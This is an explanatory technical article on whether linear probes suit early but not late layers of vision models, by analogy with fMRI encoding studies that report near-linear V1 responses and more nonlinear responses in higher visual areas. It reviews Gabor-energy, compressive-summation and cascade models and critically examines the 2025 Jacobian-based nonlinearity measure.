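# Linear probes across the depth of vision models, compared with fMRI encoding studies of visual cortex

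## What are encoding models and linear probes, and what does the comparison claim?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network. It tests whether a weighted sum of that activity predicts a chosen property of the input, such as the kind of object in a photograph. An encoding model, a tool from neuroscience, predicts how strongly a small piece of brain tissue will respond to an image. Its prediction is usually also a weighted sum, in this case of numbers computed from the image.

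The two methods share much of their mathematics, so a finding about one can look like a finding about the other. Some brain imaging studies report that early stages of the visual system respond almost linearly to image features, while later stages respond in a strongly nonlinear way. Vision models also process images in stages, so one might suspect that linear probes work well on the models' early layers and badly on their late ones.

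### The visual hierarchy and the voxel

Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, then pass through V2, V3 and V4 to areas further forward. According to *Decoding Visual fMRI Stimuli from Human Brain*, V1 and V2 mainly encode local orientation and spatial frequency (how fine a pattern of stripes is), while V4 handles contour, shape and colour. Neurons further along also have larger receptive fields, meaning they cover more of the visual field. *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE* reports that in macaques, neurons in area TEO respond to parts of faces, while neurons in TE, which is further along, respond to whole faces.

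In humans, several areas near the far end are named after what they respond to. *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* describes the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to houses, rooms and landscapes. The extrastriate body area responds to bodies. Researchers find such areas by comparing responses to different categories. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* counted a region as face-selective if it lay in an anatomically plausible place and responded clearly more to faces than to the average of all other categories. V1 to V3 are the early visual areas, V4 is intermediate, and the face, body, place and object regions are the higher areas.

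Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lets researchers record from all these areas while a person looks at pictures in a scanner. It measures neural activity indirectly, through the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) response. Active neurons need more energy, so blood flow and blood oxygen change, and the scanner detects that change a few seconds after the neural activity.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and measures one signal for each. According to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, a voxel 2.5 mm on a side pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, and in V1 it spans about 25 columns of cells with a range of preferred orientations. *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* estimates that a typical voxel in a 3-tesla scanner contains about a million neurons.

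Much recent work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, described in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues scanned eight people over a year, using a 7-tesla magnet and 1.8 mm voxels. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 different photographs, up to three times each. The processed data for one person form a very large table, with a row for each photograph, a column for each voxel, and a response strength in each cell. An encoding model is built to predict one column of that table.

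### How an encoding model works

*Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) explains the method through an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. Participants saw grey-scale photographs of natural scenes while the scanner recorded from V1, V2 and V3. The researchers passed every photograph through a bank of Gabor wavelets, which are small striped filters that fade out at the edges and vary in location, orientation and stripe width. For each voxel, they then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted its responses from the wavelet outputs.

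The model has two steps. The first computes features from pixels and is nonlinear and the same for every voxel. The second predicts the voxel's activity from those features and is linear, and it is the only part fitted to the brain data. Naselaris and colleagues call the feature space "linearizing" because, if the researcher has chosen the features well, the first step handles all the nonlinearity and a weighted sum of the features is enough to predict the activity. They keep the second step linear because they think the features an area represents should have the simplest possible relationship to its activity. Each feature space then amounts to a hypothesis about what the area represents, and the accuracy of the predictions tests it.

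Many current studies take their features from a neural network trained to recognise objects rather than from wavelets. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* (Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier, 2026) uses AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network of this kind. The first layer of AlexNet gives 46,656 numbers per image, but a participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at most 10,000 images. With more weights than data points, ordinary regression can fit the noise in the training data exactly and still predict poorly for new images.

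Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σ (response − *w* · features − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where the sum runs over the training images and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The added term makes large weights costly, so the fit spreads its reliance over many related features and avoids extreme weights on a few. The number λ sets how costly, and researchers choose it by trying several values on data left out of the fit. With λ above zero the problem has a single solution. Written for data with the means subtracted, as in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, it is *w* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with the image features in the rows of X, the responses in y, and I the identity matrix. Mulrooney and colleagues also compress each layer to 1,000 numbers before they fit anything.

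Researchers score an encoding model on images they did not use to fit it, using either the correlation between predicted and measured responses or R², the share of the variance in the responses that the predictions explain. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because it makes the same prediction every time the same image appears and so cannot explain differences in the response between showings (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. For R², it equals S²/(S² + N), where S² is the variance that the images cause and N is the noise variance that remains after averaging over repeats.

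Allen and colleagues report an average ceiling of 36% in visual cortex, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. In a voxel with that ceiling, a model with an R² of 0.27 would explain three quarters of the explainable variance, although it would look poor if the ceiling were ignored.

### Layers of a vision model

A convolutional network such as AlexNet slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. A simple nonlinear step follows, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the previous layer's output. AlexNet has five of these convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum over the whole previous layer. The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each image category. Without the nonlinear steps, the whole stack would reduce to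 a single linear map from the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Vision transformers, the other main family, start by cutting the image into square patches. An image 224 pixels on a side yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers and maps it linearly to a vector called the patch embedding, as *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes. Each layer then updates every patch embedding in two steps. It first adds information from other patches, in proportions that depend on the image (an operation called attention), and then applies a small nonlinear network. By the later layers, a patch embedding can carry information about parts of the image far outside its own square.

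Most versions add one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and summarizes the image. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the architecture, the average of the patch embeddings worked about as well as the class token for classification once each had a suitable learning rate. Either can provide a single vector per image from a given layer.

### How a linear probe works

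To probe a layer, a researcher runs labelled images through the network, stores the activations at that layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them, leaving the network itself unchanged. The classifier's score on new images measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. If the score is high, the labelled property is linearly decodable from that layer. The researcher repeats this at other layers and plots the scores against depth.

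Alain and Bengio named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Their probe computes softmax(*W h* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations, *W* holds one row of weights for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a continuous target, such as the distance to a surface, linear regression replaces the classifier.

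Linear probes suit image classifiers because these networks themselves end in a linear classifier. A probe at an earlier layer therefore measures how far the features there already have the form that the last step requires. The fit is also reliable because it cannot get stuck in a false minimum. As in fMRI encoding studies, a large number of features causes problems. The first layers of one network have a few million activations per image, so Alain and Bengio fitted the probe to a random subset of them. For another network, they averaged each filter's output over all positions.

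A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, often a small neural network. The network computes many weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative sums to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. It can therefore respond to combinations of activations, such as two units being active together, whereas a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. This flexibility requires more parameters. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) fits both kinds of probe to a vision transformer to predict how far away things are, and its nonlinear probe has 257 times as many parameters as its linear one.

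Linear probes are still widely used. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) applies them to every layer of vision and language models, and to the separate components within each layer.

### The two formulas side by side

Reduced to one line each, the methods look almost identical:

voxel response = *w* · features(image) + *b*

label score = *w* · layer(image) + *b*

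| | Encoding model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | The feature extractor: a wavelet bank, a set of labels or a trained network | The trained network |
| Fitted | *w* and *b*, separately for each voxel | *w* and *b*, separately for each class or quantity |
| Predicted | A measured brain response | A label or quantity that comes with the image |
| Upper limit on the score | The noise ceiling | Perfect prediction, if the labels are correct |
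| Object of study | The voxel, on the left of the formula | The layer, on the right of the formula |

When an encoding model takes its features from a network layer, its equation has the same right-hand side as a probe's, and only the target differs. As the last row of the table shows, the two also differ in direction, because an encoding model predicts the system under study from features, while a probe predicts a feature from the system under study. The neuroscience equivalent of a probe is the decoding model, which predicts a label from the responses of many voxels at once. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace network probes back to fMRI decoders of the early 2000s. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat "decoding model" and "probe" as synonyms and note that encoding models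 are comparatively rare in work on artificial networks.

### Linear in what?

A response is linear in a set of numbers describing an image if the same weighted sum of those numbers, plus a constant, gives the response for every image. A response can be linear in one such set and highly nonlinear in another, so calling it linear is meaningful only once the set is specified.

A voxel's response can be perfectly linear in a hand-built feature and far from linear in pixels. For example, a standard way to make the output of Gabor wavelets insensitive to the exact position of the light and dark stripes is to use two wavelets a quarter of a cycle apart, square both outputs, and add the squares. If a voxel's response were exactly proportional to this sum, it would be linear in that feature. Now consider the photograph's negative, in which every pixel lies as far below mean grey as it used to lie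 above it. If the response were also linear in the pixels, its difference from the response to a plain grey image would change sign. Instead, the response stays the same because the squares do.

Hand-built features can also be much more abstract. Naselaris and colleagues describe an encoding model whose only features were category labels for each scene. If "contains a face" were one of the features, a model would need only one weight to describe a hypothetical voxel that responded equally to every photograph with a face in it and to nothing else, whereas no set of weights on pixels would reproduce that voxel's responses.

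Network activations are a third kind of description, and they change from layer to layer. They are one nonlinear step away from the pixels in the first layer and many steps away in the last. Calling a voxel "linear" in the last layer's activations means that the network has already performed whatever nonlinear computation the voxel's response requires.

We can ask how nonlinearly a response depends on the image, how well a linear map from a given feature space predicts that response, or whether a linear probe can decode some property from a layer. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

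### The claim

The most direct recent source on the brain is *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports more linear responses in primary visual cortex and stronger nonlinearity in higher areas. *LinBridge* (2024) had suggested a similar progression. The link to vision models comes from studies that use networks as feature extractors. In two such studies summarised by Mulrooney and colleagues, early convolutional layers tended to predict early visual areas better, and later layers tended to predict higher areas better.

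1. The responses of voxels in early visual areas are close to linear in image features.
2. The responses of voxels in higher visual areas are strongly nonlinear in image features.
3. Vision models share this hierarchy: their early layers resemble early visual areas, and their late layers resemble higher ones.
4. Therefore linear probes suit the early layers of a vision model and miss much of what the late layers represent.

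The "image features" in the first two steps could be, for example, pixels or the activations of a trained network. With pixels, the steps describe everything that happens between the picture and the voxel, but with activations they describe only what remains after the network's nonlinear processing.

If this conclusion is right, a nonlinear probe should be only slightly more accurate than a linear one in the first layers, and its advantage should grow towards the last. A low linear score at a late layer would then be weak evidence that the layer lacks the property, and the usual curve of linear probe accuracy against depth would understate how much information the late layers contain.

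## How linear are voxel responses in early and higher visual areas?

The cleanest tests of the first two premises use features defined by an explicit formula applied to the image. The formula shows exactly how much nonlinear computation comes before the linear readout, whereas a trained network spreads that computation over many layers.

### Gabor energies

The wavelet experiment that Naselaris and colleagues describe comes from *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008). The researchers fitted their models to the responses of two people, both of them authors, to 1,750 photographs. They then showed the participants 120 new photographs and tried to identify each one from the brain activity. The models predicted a pattern over 500 voxels for every candidate photograph, and the researchers picked the candidate whose prediction correlated best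 with the measured pattern. They correctly identified 110 of the 120 photographs for one participant and 86 for the other, compared with about one expected from guessing.

The features behind these predictions are contrast energies. Each is the sum of squares introduced earlier, with a square root added, so that for a pair of wavelets with outputs *a* and *b*

energy = √(*a*² + *b*²)

Because of the square root, every energy doubles when the contrast of a photograph doubles, as a linear function of the pixels would. But a photograph and its negative have the same energies, so the features are still nonlinear in the pixels.

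Kay and colleagues also tried leaving out the squaring, which made each prediction a weighted sum of raw filter outputs and therefore linear in the pixels. The fits were very poor. This is unsurprising, because a voxel pools neurons that respond best to light in a given spot with neurons that respond best to dark there. But it means that premise 1, read as a claim about pixels, fails in the area where it should be most likely to hold.

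V1 responses look close to linear in Gabor energies, and responses in V2, V3 and V4 look less so. Among voxels with a strong signal, the model predicted new responses significantly better than chance in 94% of V1 voxels for one participant and 93% for the other, compared with 85% and 79% in V2 and 61% and 62% in V3. It predicted V4 responses poorly. Noise is unlikely to explain the decline, since the comparison covers only voxels with a strong signal. The researchers attribute it to Gabor energies being the wrong features beyond V1. V3 responses are less linear in these features, but a different formula might suit them better.

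### The nonlinearity that remains in V1

Even in V1, a weighted sum of energies is an approximation. *Encoding and decoding V1 fMRI responses to natural images* (Vu, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2011) reexamined 1,331 V1 voxels from one participant and found that, in almost all of them, the energy model's errors followed a curve when plotted against its predicted responses. If a weighted sum were the right form, the errors would scatter evenly around zero at every predicted response.

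One likely reason is contrast saturation: V1 neurons respond less and less to each further step in contrast. Vu and colleagues first replaced each energy with a flatter function, log(1 + energy), which improved R² by a median of 5.5% and left the curve in place. They then let the data choose the shape:

response = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here each *x* is one of the log-transformed energies and each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the voxel, with a penalty that sets most of the curves to zero. This model improved R² by a median of 26.4% over the original energy model and 19.9% over the logarithmic one, among voxels where both models being compared had an R² above 0.1. It picked the wrong photograph out of 11,500 about 28% of the time, compared with about 40% for the two fixed formulas.

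V1 responses remain substantially nonlinear after the squaring step, at least in this one person. The estimate covers only one kind of nonlinearity, because the model applies a separate curve to each feature and has no term for interactions between features, such as one orientation suppressing the response to another.

### Compressive spatial summation

Photographs vary in too many ways at once to show which operation makes a voxel's response nonlinear, so Kay, Winawer and colleagues (2013) used much simpler images in *Compressive spatial summation in human visual cortex*. Five people viewed black-and-white noise patterns through 69 different apertures, such as the area left of a vertical line, the area right of it, or a central disc. Some apertures were complementary, so the researchers could test directly whether the response to the whole equalled the sum of the responses to the parts.

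It did not in any of the 11 visual areas they mapped. In V1 the response to the whole was typically 0.78 of the sum. In an example voxel from V3 it was 0.59, and the areas beyond V1 generally fell further short than V1 did. To describe this, the researchers fitted each voxel with

response = *g* × (summed contrast in the receptive field)ⁿ

The sum weights each location by a bell-shaped function centred on the voxel's receptive field, *g* is an overall gain, and *n* is an exponent. Summation over space is linear if *n* is 1 and compressive if *n* is below 1.

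Suppose two patches of pattern contribute equally to the sum, and each alone produces a response of 1. Showing both doubles the sum, so the response becomes 2ⁿ. This is 2 when *n* = 1, 1.62 when *n* = 0.7, and 1.23 when *n* = 0.3. In the last case, the second patch adds less than a quarter of what the first did.

The fitted exponents were at the low end of that range. The median was below about 0.35 in every area, including V1, and lower still beyond V1. When Kay and colleagues compared receptive fields of equal size, V3 was still more compressive than V2, and V2 more than V1, so the difference was not a by-product of receptive field size.

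Although an exponent of around 0.3 is far from linear, the version of the model with *n* fixed at 1 predicted V1 almost as well. Letting *n* vary added only 1.3% of variance in V1 on held-out data, compared with substantial gains in higher areas. V1 receptive fields are small, so few of the 69 apertures had an edge running through any given one. The other apertures either covered the receptive field or missed it. A straight line fits those two cases as well as any curve, because both can pass through two points. The small gain in V1 therefore reflects the stimuli as much as V1, and a high score for a linear model is weak evidence that the response is linear.

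Voxel size also affects how linear responses appear. An earlier fMRI study by Hansen and colleagues reported linear summation in V1, using voxels about three times larger in volume. A larger voxel is more likely to contain some neurons that respond to only one of the two parts and some that respond only to the other, and their responses add. Some of the linearity in early visual cortex may therefore come from averaging over neurons that are individually less linear.

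Two control experiments suggest that a simple ceiling on the response does not explain the compressive summation. Summation was still compressive when the patterns had only 5% contrast and the responses were far from their maximum. In every area except V1 and V2, pictures of objects evoked larger responses than the full noise pattern did, so the noise had not driven those areas to their maximum response.

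Compression may also help keep responses stable when an object moves or grows, because a small overlap with the receptive field already produces most of the response. The model's exponents were fitted to noise patterns, but it still predicted how responses varied with the size of real objects, including the near-constant responses in some higher areas. It could not predict that objects would drive some areas more strongly than noise, and accounting for this required an extra scale factor.

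### From pixels to V4 in two stages

The summation model takes a map of where the contrast is as its input, so it doesn't model how contrast is computed from pixels. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Kay, Winawer and colleagues, 2013) presents a model that starts from the image itself and tests it on 156 stimuli, including gratings at several contrasts and noise patterns in different places.

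The first stage computes Gabor energies and divides each by the total activity of filters at the same position. This divisive normalization makes responses level off as contrast rises. The second stage measures how much the normalized energy varies within the receptive field by subtracting the average, squaring and summing, then applies a compressive exponent. The model therefore predicts a weak response to a grating that fills the receptive field evenly and a strong response to a few well-separated contours. It has eight adjustable parameters per voxel.

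| Area | Energy model, 2008: strong-signal voxels predicted above chance (two participants) | Cascade model, 2013: explainable variance predicted, test patterns | Cascade model, 2013: explainable variance predicted, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 94%, 93% | 88% | 65% |
| V2 | 85%, 79% | 92% | 72% |
| V3 | 61%, 62% | 89% | 69% |
| V4 | Poor fits | 84% | 59% |

The columns use different measures, so only the trend down each column is comparable. The energy model's performance drops quickly after V1. The cascade model, which has more nonlinear steps, performs about equally well through V4. Its scores for objects are lower in every area, perhaps because objects contain features that it does not compute.

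A simple version of the energy model did badly on these 156 stimuli, even in V1. Kay and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier success on photographs, because a simple model can do well when the stimuli cover a narrow range, for instance of contrasts. Whether a voxel's response is close to linear therefore always depends on the set of images as well as the set of features.

In this model, the two kinds of nonlinearity changed differently from V1 to V4. The exponent became more compressive from V1 to V2 to V3, with no significant difference between V3 and V4. Sensitivity to variation in contrast was stronger in V2 and V3 than in V1, but about the same in V4 as in V1. Even in V1, the model predicted responses best with the second stage included. The researchers tentatively attribute this to feedback from later areas.

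In the summation study, Kay and colleagues also simulated a network with three layers of artificial units. Every unit summed over a small neighbourhood of the layer below and raised the result to the power 0.5. They then fitted example units from each layer with the one-step formula, which goes straight from the image to the response. The fits were almost perfect, with exponents of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.17. Relative to the image, the third layer looked far more nonlinear than the first, although all three layers were equally nonlinear relative to their own inputs. We should therefore expect nonlinearity to rise along the visual hierarchy even if every step is identical, so the rise does not imply that the last steps are special.

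### Timing

All the models so far treat the image as static. In *Rethinking simultaneous suppression in visual cortex via compressive spatiotemporal population receptive fields*, Kupers, Kim and Grill-Spector (2024) also varied timing. Ten people saw four coloured squares, either all at once or one after another, with each square visible for the same total time. A voxel that summed linearly over space and time would respond equally in both cases.

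In V1, the response to simultaneous squares was 0.81 to 0.85 times the response to sequential ones, depending on the squares' size and duration. The uncertainty range included 1 for three of the four combinations of size and duration. In VO1 and VO2, two areas beyond V4, the ratio was 0.40 to 0.70, and the drop was larger for long presentations than for short ones, which a purely spatial account does not predict.

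Kupers and colleagues compared a linear model, a compressive spatial model, and a spatiotemporal model that tracks when stimuli appear, stay on and disappear, then applies a compressive exponent. The spatiotemporal model explained more variance than the other two, by about 5% in V1 and up to about 12% in VO1 and VO2. In V1, the linear model explained 1.4% more variance than the compressive spatial model. The researchers conclude that V1 voxels add up inputs almost linearly across space but not across time.

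That seems to conflict with the 2013 result, in which the compressive model did better in V1 by 1.3%. Both margins are tiny, and the new experiment was even less suited to testing spatial summation in V1, because a typical V1 receptive field covered just one square. The finding about time is harder to dismiss. V1 voxels responded more to many short flashes than to a few long ones with the same total duration. An experiment that shows every photograph for the same length of time, as the 2008 study did, is unlikely to reveal this nonlinearity.

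### Macaques

Compression increases from early to higher visual areas in humans, but it was similar across areas in two macaques, whose visual system resembles ours. Klink, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Population receptive fields in nonhuman primates from whole-brain fMRI and large-scale neurophysiology*, fitted the same compressive formula to the macaques' fMRI responses as they watched a checkered bar move across a screen. The exponents were between 0.2 and 0.4 in all areas. Those in early visual cortex were similar to the values for human V1, but those in higher areas were less compressive than in humans.

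Two monkeys are a small sample, and the species may differ, as Klink and colleagues suggest. In their data, the compressive model's gain in accuracy over a linear one generally grew in higher areas, even though the exponent stayed about the same. Larger receptive fields are a likely cause, since a moving bar more often covers them only partly, and the two models' predictions differ when the overlap is partial. Whether nonlinearity appears to increase in higher areas therefore depends on whether a study reports the gain in accuracy or the exponent.

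### How much of this is blood flow?

Some of the compression could arise between the neurons and the BOLD response. Vu and colleagues name blood flow and oxygenation as one possible source of the nonlinearity they found in V1. Kay and colleagues warn that if the BOLD response is not proportional to total neural activity, the exponents in their cascade model will differ from the neural ones.

If neural activity follows the summed contrast to the power *m*, and the BOLD response follows neural activity to the power *h*, the measured exponent is *n* = *m* × *h*. If *h* were 0.8 in every area, a measured exponent of 0.3 would correspond to a neural exponent of 0.375. Every area, including V1, would look more compressive than its neurons are, but the ratio between the exponents of two areas would stay the same. A shared blood-flow effect therefore could not by itself produce a difference between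 V1 and higher areas, because that would require blood flow to follow neural activity differently from one area to the next.

In the summation study, Kay and colleagues attribute the compression mainly to neurons. They cite the differences between areas, similar effects in single neurons of MT, a motion-sensitive area, and similar effects in recordings from electrodes on the surface of human V1 to V4, which do not depend on blood flow. In the macaque study, Klink and colleagues recorded from 1,024 electrodes in each of two further monkeys, in V1 and V4, and the compressive model fit those signals best as well. Together, these results are good evidence that much of the compression is neural, but they do not show what percentage comes from blood flow.

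### Matching network layers to areas

Researchers have no formulas of this kind for the areas that respond to faces, places and objects, because nobody has a short formula for a category such as "face". For these areas, they use trained networks instead and test which layer best matches each area.

*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) compared network layers with cortical regions without fitting any weights. It used representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently a network layer responds to the two images in every pair, does the same for a patch of cortex, and correlates the two sets of differences. Low layers matched only the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, while high layers matched regions further forward. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* (2024) found the same order with a version of AlexNet.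 The review *Representational formats of human memory traces* lists several more studies with this result, including an fMRI study by Güçlü and van Gerven.

Each layer adds a nonlinear step, so the pattern suggests that more of these steps lie between the image and the responses of higher areas than those of early areas. This evidence is indirect, because late layers also draw on larger parts of the image and have features closer to the categories the network was trained to classify. Moreover, an encoding model's readout is linear both from an early layer to V1 and from a late layer to a face area.

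The gradient is in some dispute. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (2022) used a linear map in the opposite direction, from brain activity to the activity of one layer in VGG-16, and let the rest of the network classify the image. Classification worked best when the brain activity entered at a late layer, whichever area it came from, including V1. This tests whether brain activity can drive the network to the right answer, whereas the other studies test how much structure a layer and an area share, so both results can be correct. But the 2022 result weakens any argument that treats early layers as stand-ins for V1 and late layers as stand-ins for face areas.

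### What is left of premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 holds if "image features" means contrast energies and "close to" allows for some nonlinearity, but it is false if the features are pixels. A weighted sum of contrast energies predicts V1 voxel responses well enough to identify photographs from them. The responses still show a measurable nonlinearity, which is more obvious when the stimuli cover a wide range of contrasts, sizes or durations. The approximation is already noticeably worse in V2 and V3.

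In humans, premise 2 holds as a difference of degree. Areas beyond V1 sum contrast more compressively than V1 does, and predicting their responses well takes more nonlinear steps. But V1's own exponent is far below 1, so calling early cortex linear and late cortex nonlinear overstates the difference. In macaques, the exponents don't clearly differ between early and late areas.

The formula-based evidence is also incomplete for the areas that matter most to the comparison with late layers. The cascade model only goes up to V4, and the summation model predicts how responses vary with position and size but doesn't explain why a face area prefers faces. For those areas the argument relies on network features, so premise 2 concerns only the nonlinearity that remains after the network's processing. Gao and colleagues designed their Jacobian study to measure that nonlinearity.

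## What does the 2025 Jacobian study measure, and how far does it support the claim?

Gao and colleagues asked how much nonlinearity remains between a trained network's features and a voxel's response, and whether it grows from early to higher visual areas. The usual test is to fit a linear and a nonlinear encoding model to the same voxels and compare their accuracy. The two models were almost equally accurate in their data, so they designed a measure of the fitted nonlinear model itself.

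### Two encoders and one embedding

The study uses data from the four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset who completed every session (S1, S2, S5 and S7). According to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, each saw 9,000 photographs unique to them and 1,000 shared ones. Gao and colleagues trained their models on 8,000 photographs, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the shared 1,000.

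The features come from CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions. The final layer of its image half, a vision transformer, supplies 768 numbers per photograph. The researchers fitted two encoders to these numbers. Each has four fully connected layers, with skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. One encoder applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between its layers. The other is otherwise identical but has no ReLU, so it is linear. Each encoder predicts all of a participant's voxels at once, so the voxels share the hidden layers and only the weights in the last step are specific to one voxel.

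The two encoders predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. Both explained up to 74% of the variance, and the difference in R² was close to zero over most of the cortex, with small differences in higher areas. In participant S1, the R² values of the two encoders correlated across voxels at 0.82 or above in all ten visual areas. In the other three participants, the lowest correlation was 0.86.

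These correlations are weaker evidence than the maps, because one encoder could score half as well as the other in every voxel and the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. The correlations were also lowest in V1, even though the encoders should agree most closely in a nearly linear area. Perhaps V1 scores were so low that noise caused much of the variation between voxels.

The group's earlier study, *LinBridge*, reached a different result. In one participant, its nonlinear encoder predicted 24,490 voxels better than chance, compared with 16,084 for its linear encoder. That study used 512 CLIP features and two-layer encoders, and either difference could have affected the result. But the researchers also extracted a single fixed set of slopes from the nonlinear encoder, and in some regions this linear component predicted about as well as the full encoder, or better. This suggests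 that the linear encoder scored lower partly because of how it was trained, not only because it was linear.

Gao and colleagues conclude from the near-equal scores that CLIP has already done most of the nonlinear computation. If so, comparing accuracy reveals little about how nonlinear a voxel is.

### How JNE works

Their alternative, Jacobian-based Nonlinearity Evaluation (JNE), uses the slopes of the nonlinear encoder. A slope is how much a voxel's predicted response changes when one feature rises slightly, and the Jacobian is the table of all these slopes for one photograph. The table is the same for every photograph in a linear encoder, but it varies in the ReLU encoder because different photographs switch off different hidden units.

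For one voxel, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each test photograph *i*, find the slope *s*ᵢⱼ for each of the 768 features *j*.
2. Average each slope over the 1,000 photographs to get a mean slope *m*ⱼ.
3. Add up how far the photograph's slopes lie from these means, ignoring signs (the L1 norm): *d*ᵢ = Σⱼ |*s*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ|
4. Take the standard deviation of *d*ᵢ over the photographs. This is the voxel's JNE.

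If the encoder is linear, every *d*ᵢ is zero and so is JNE. JNE is also zero for a nonlinear encoder whose *d*ᵢ are all equal, because the last step measures how much the *d*ᵢ differ between photographs. Their average would instead measure how far the slopes typically lie from their means.

### A voxel with one feature

An example that is not in the paper but follows from the definition shows why this matters. Suppose a voxel depends on a single feature, and its predicted response is zero below some threshold and rises with a slope of 1 above it, as a ReLU does. Let *p* be the fraction of photographs for which the feature is above the threshold.

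The slope is 1 for those photographs and 0 for the rest, so the mean slope is *p*. The distance from the mean is 1 − *p* for photographs above the threshold and *p* for those below it. These two distances differ by |1 − 2*p*|, and the standard deviation is this difference multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)):

JNE = |1 − 2*p*| · √(*p*(1 − *p*))

| Fraction of photographs above threshold | Distance from mean slope, above threshold | Distance from mean slope, below threshold | Average distance | JNE |
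|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.217 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A JNE of zero does not prove that a response is linear. The voxels in the third and last rows both have a JNE of zero, but only the last is linear over these photographs. The third has a sharp bend in the middle of its range, and its JNE is zero because its slope is equally far from the mean for every photograph.

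Exact cancellation is unlikely with 768 features, because the 768 distances would have to add up to the same total for every photograph. But the first three rows show that JNE falls as the average distance rises, which is a problem even without exact cancellation. JNE is high when the slopes are unusual for a minority of photographs, as they plausibly are in an area that responds mainly to faces or bodies. Part of a high score could therefore reflect how selective a voxel is.

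### Tests on artificial data

Gao and colleagues first tested JNE on single artificial neurons with four common activation functions. For each function, they computed JNE in a narrow window that moved along the input range. Each curve closely resembled that function's second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For ReLU, JNE was zero except for a peak at the bend.

The paper rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides the height of that peak. A window centred on the bend has about half its inputs on each side, as in the third row above. If its 1,001 inputs are evenly spaced, JNE at the bend is only about 0.0005. The test shows that JNE can locate a bend, but the rescaled curve can't show whether the peak's height is appropriate.

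The researchers then measured JNE in an untrained network with 768 inputs and one output. JNE was zero without activation functions, about 0.12 with one in the shallow position, 0.14 with one in the deep position, and 0.16 with both. The values hardly changed with the choice of activation function or the scale of the inputs. In these networks, at least, adding nonlinear steps raised JNE as intended.

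### The order of the areas

In the brain data, JNE was lowest in V1, intermediate in V2 to V4 taken together, and highest in the higher areas. These higher areas were the extrastriate body area (EBA), two parts of the fusiform face area (FFA-1 and FFA-2), and three areas that respond to scenes: the parahippocampal place area (PPA), the retrosplenial cortex (RSC) and the occipital place area (OPA).

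The size of the difference can also be estimated from figures in the paper. To see which photographs contributed most, the researchers sorted the test photographs into 43 groups of similar images. For each photograph, they squared the difference between *d*ᵢ and its average. The mean of these squares over all photographs is JNE squared, so the square root of an area's average gives a typical JNE. The values below are for S1 and weight all 43 groups equally, whatever their size.

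| Area | Typical JNE | Squared score, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.117 | 0.010–0.021 |
| V2 | 0.116 | 0.011–0.020 |
| V3 | 0.122 | 0.012–0.023 |
| V4 | 0.129 | 0.013–0.026 |
| OPA | 0.137 | 0.015–0.026 |
| RSC | 0.138 | 0.013–0.034 |
| PPA | 0.140 | 0.015–0.028 |
| FFA-1 | 0.147 | 0.014–0.062 |
| FFA-2 | 0.174 | 0.015–0.095 |
| EBA | 0.177 | 0.018–0.097 |

The order is as reported, but the differences are modest. JNE is about the same in V1 and V2, about 20% higher in the scene areas than in V1, and about 50% higher in EBA than in V1. If JNE is a fair measure of nonlinearity, V1 is still about two thirds as nonlinear as EBA, the highest area. The results therefore support the claim that V1 is less nonlinear than EBA much better than the claim that V1 is close to linear.

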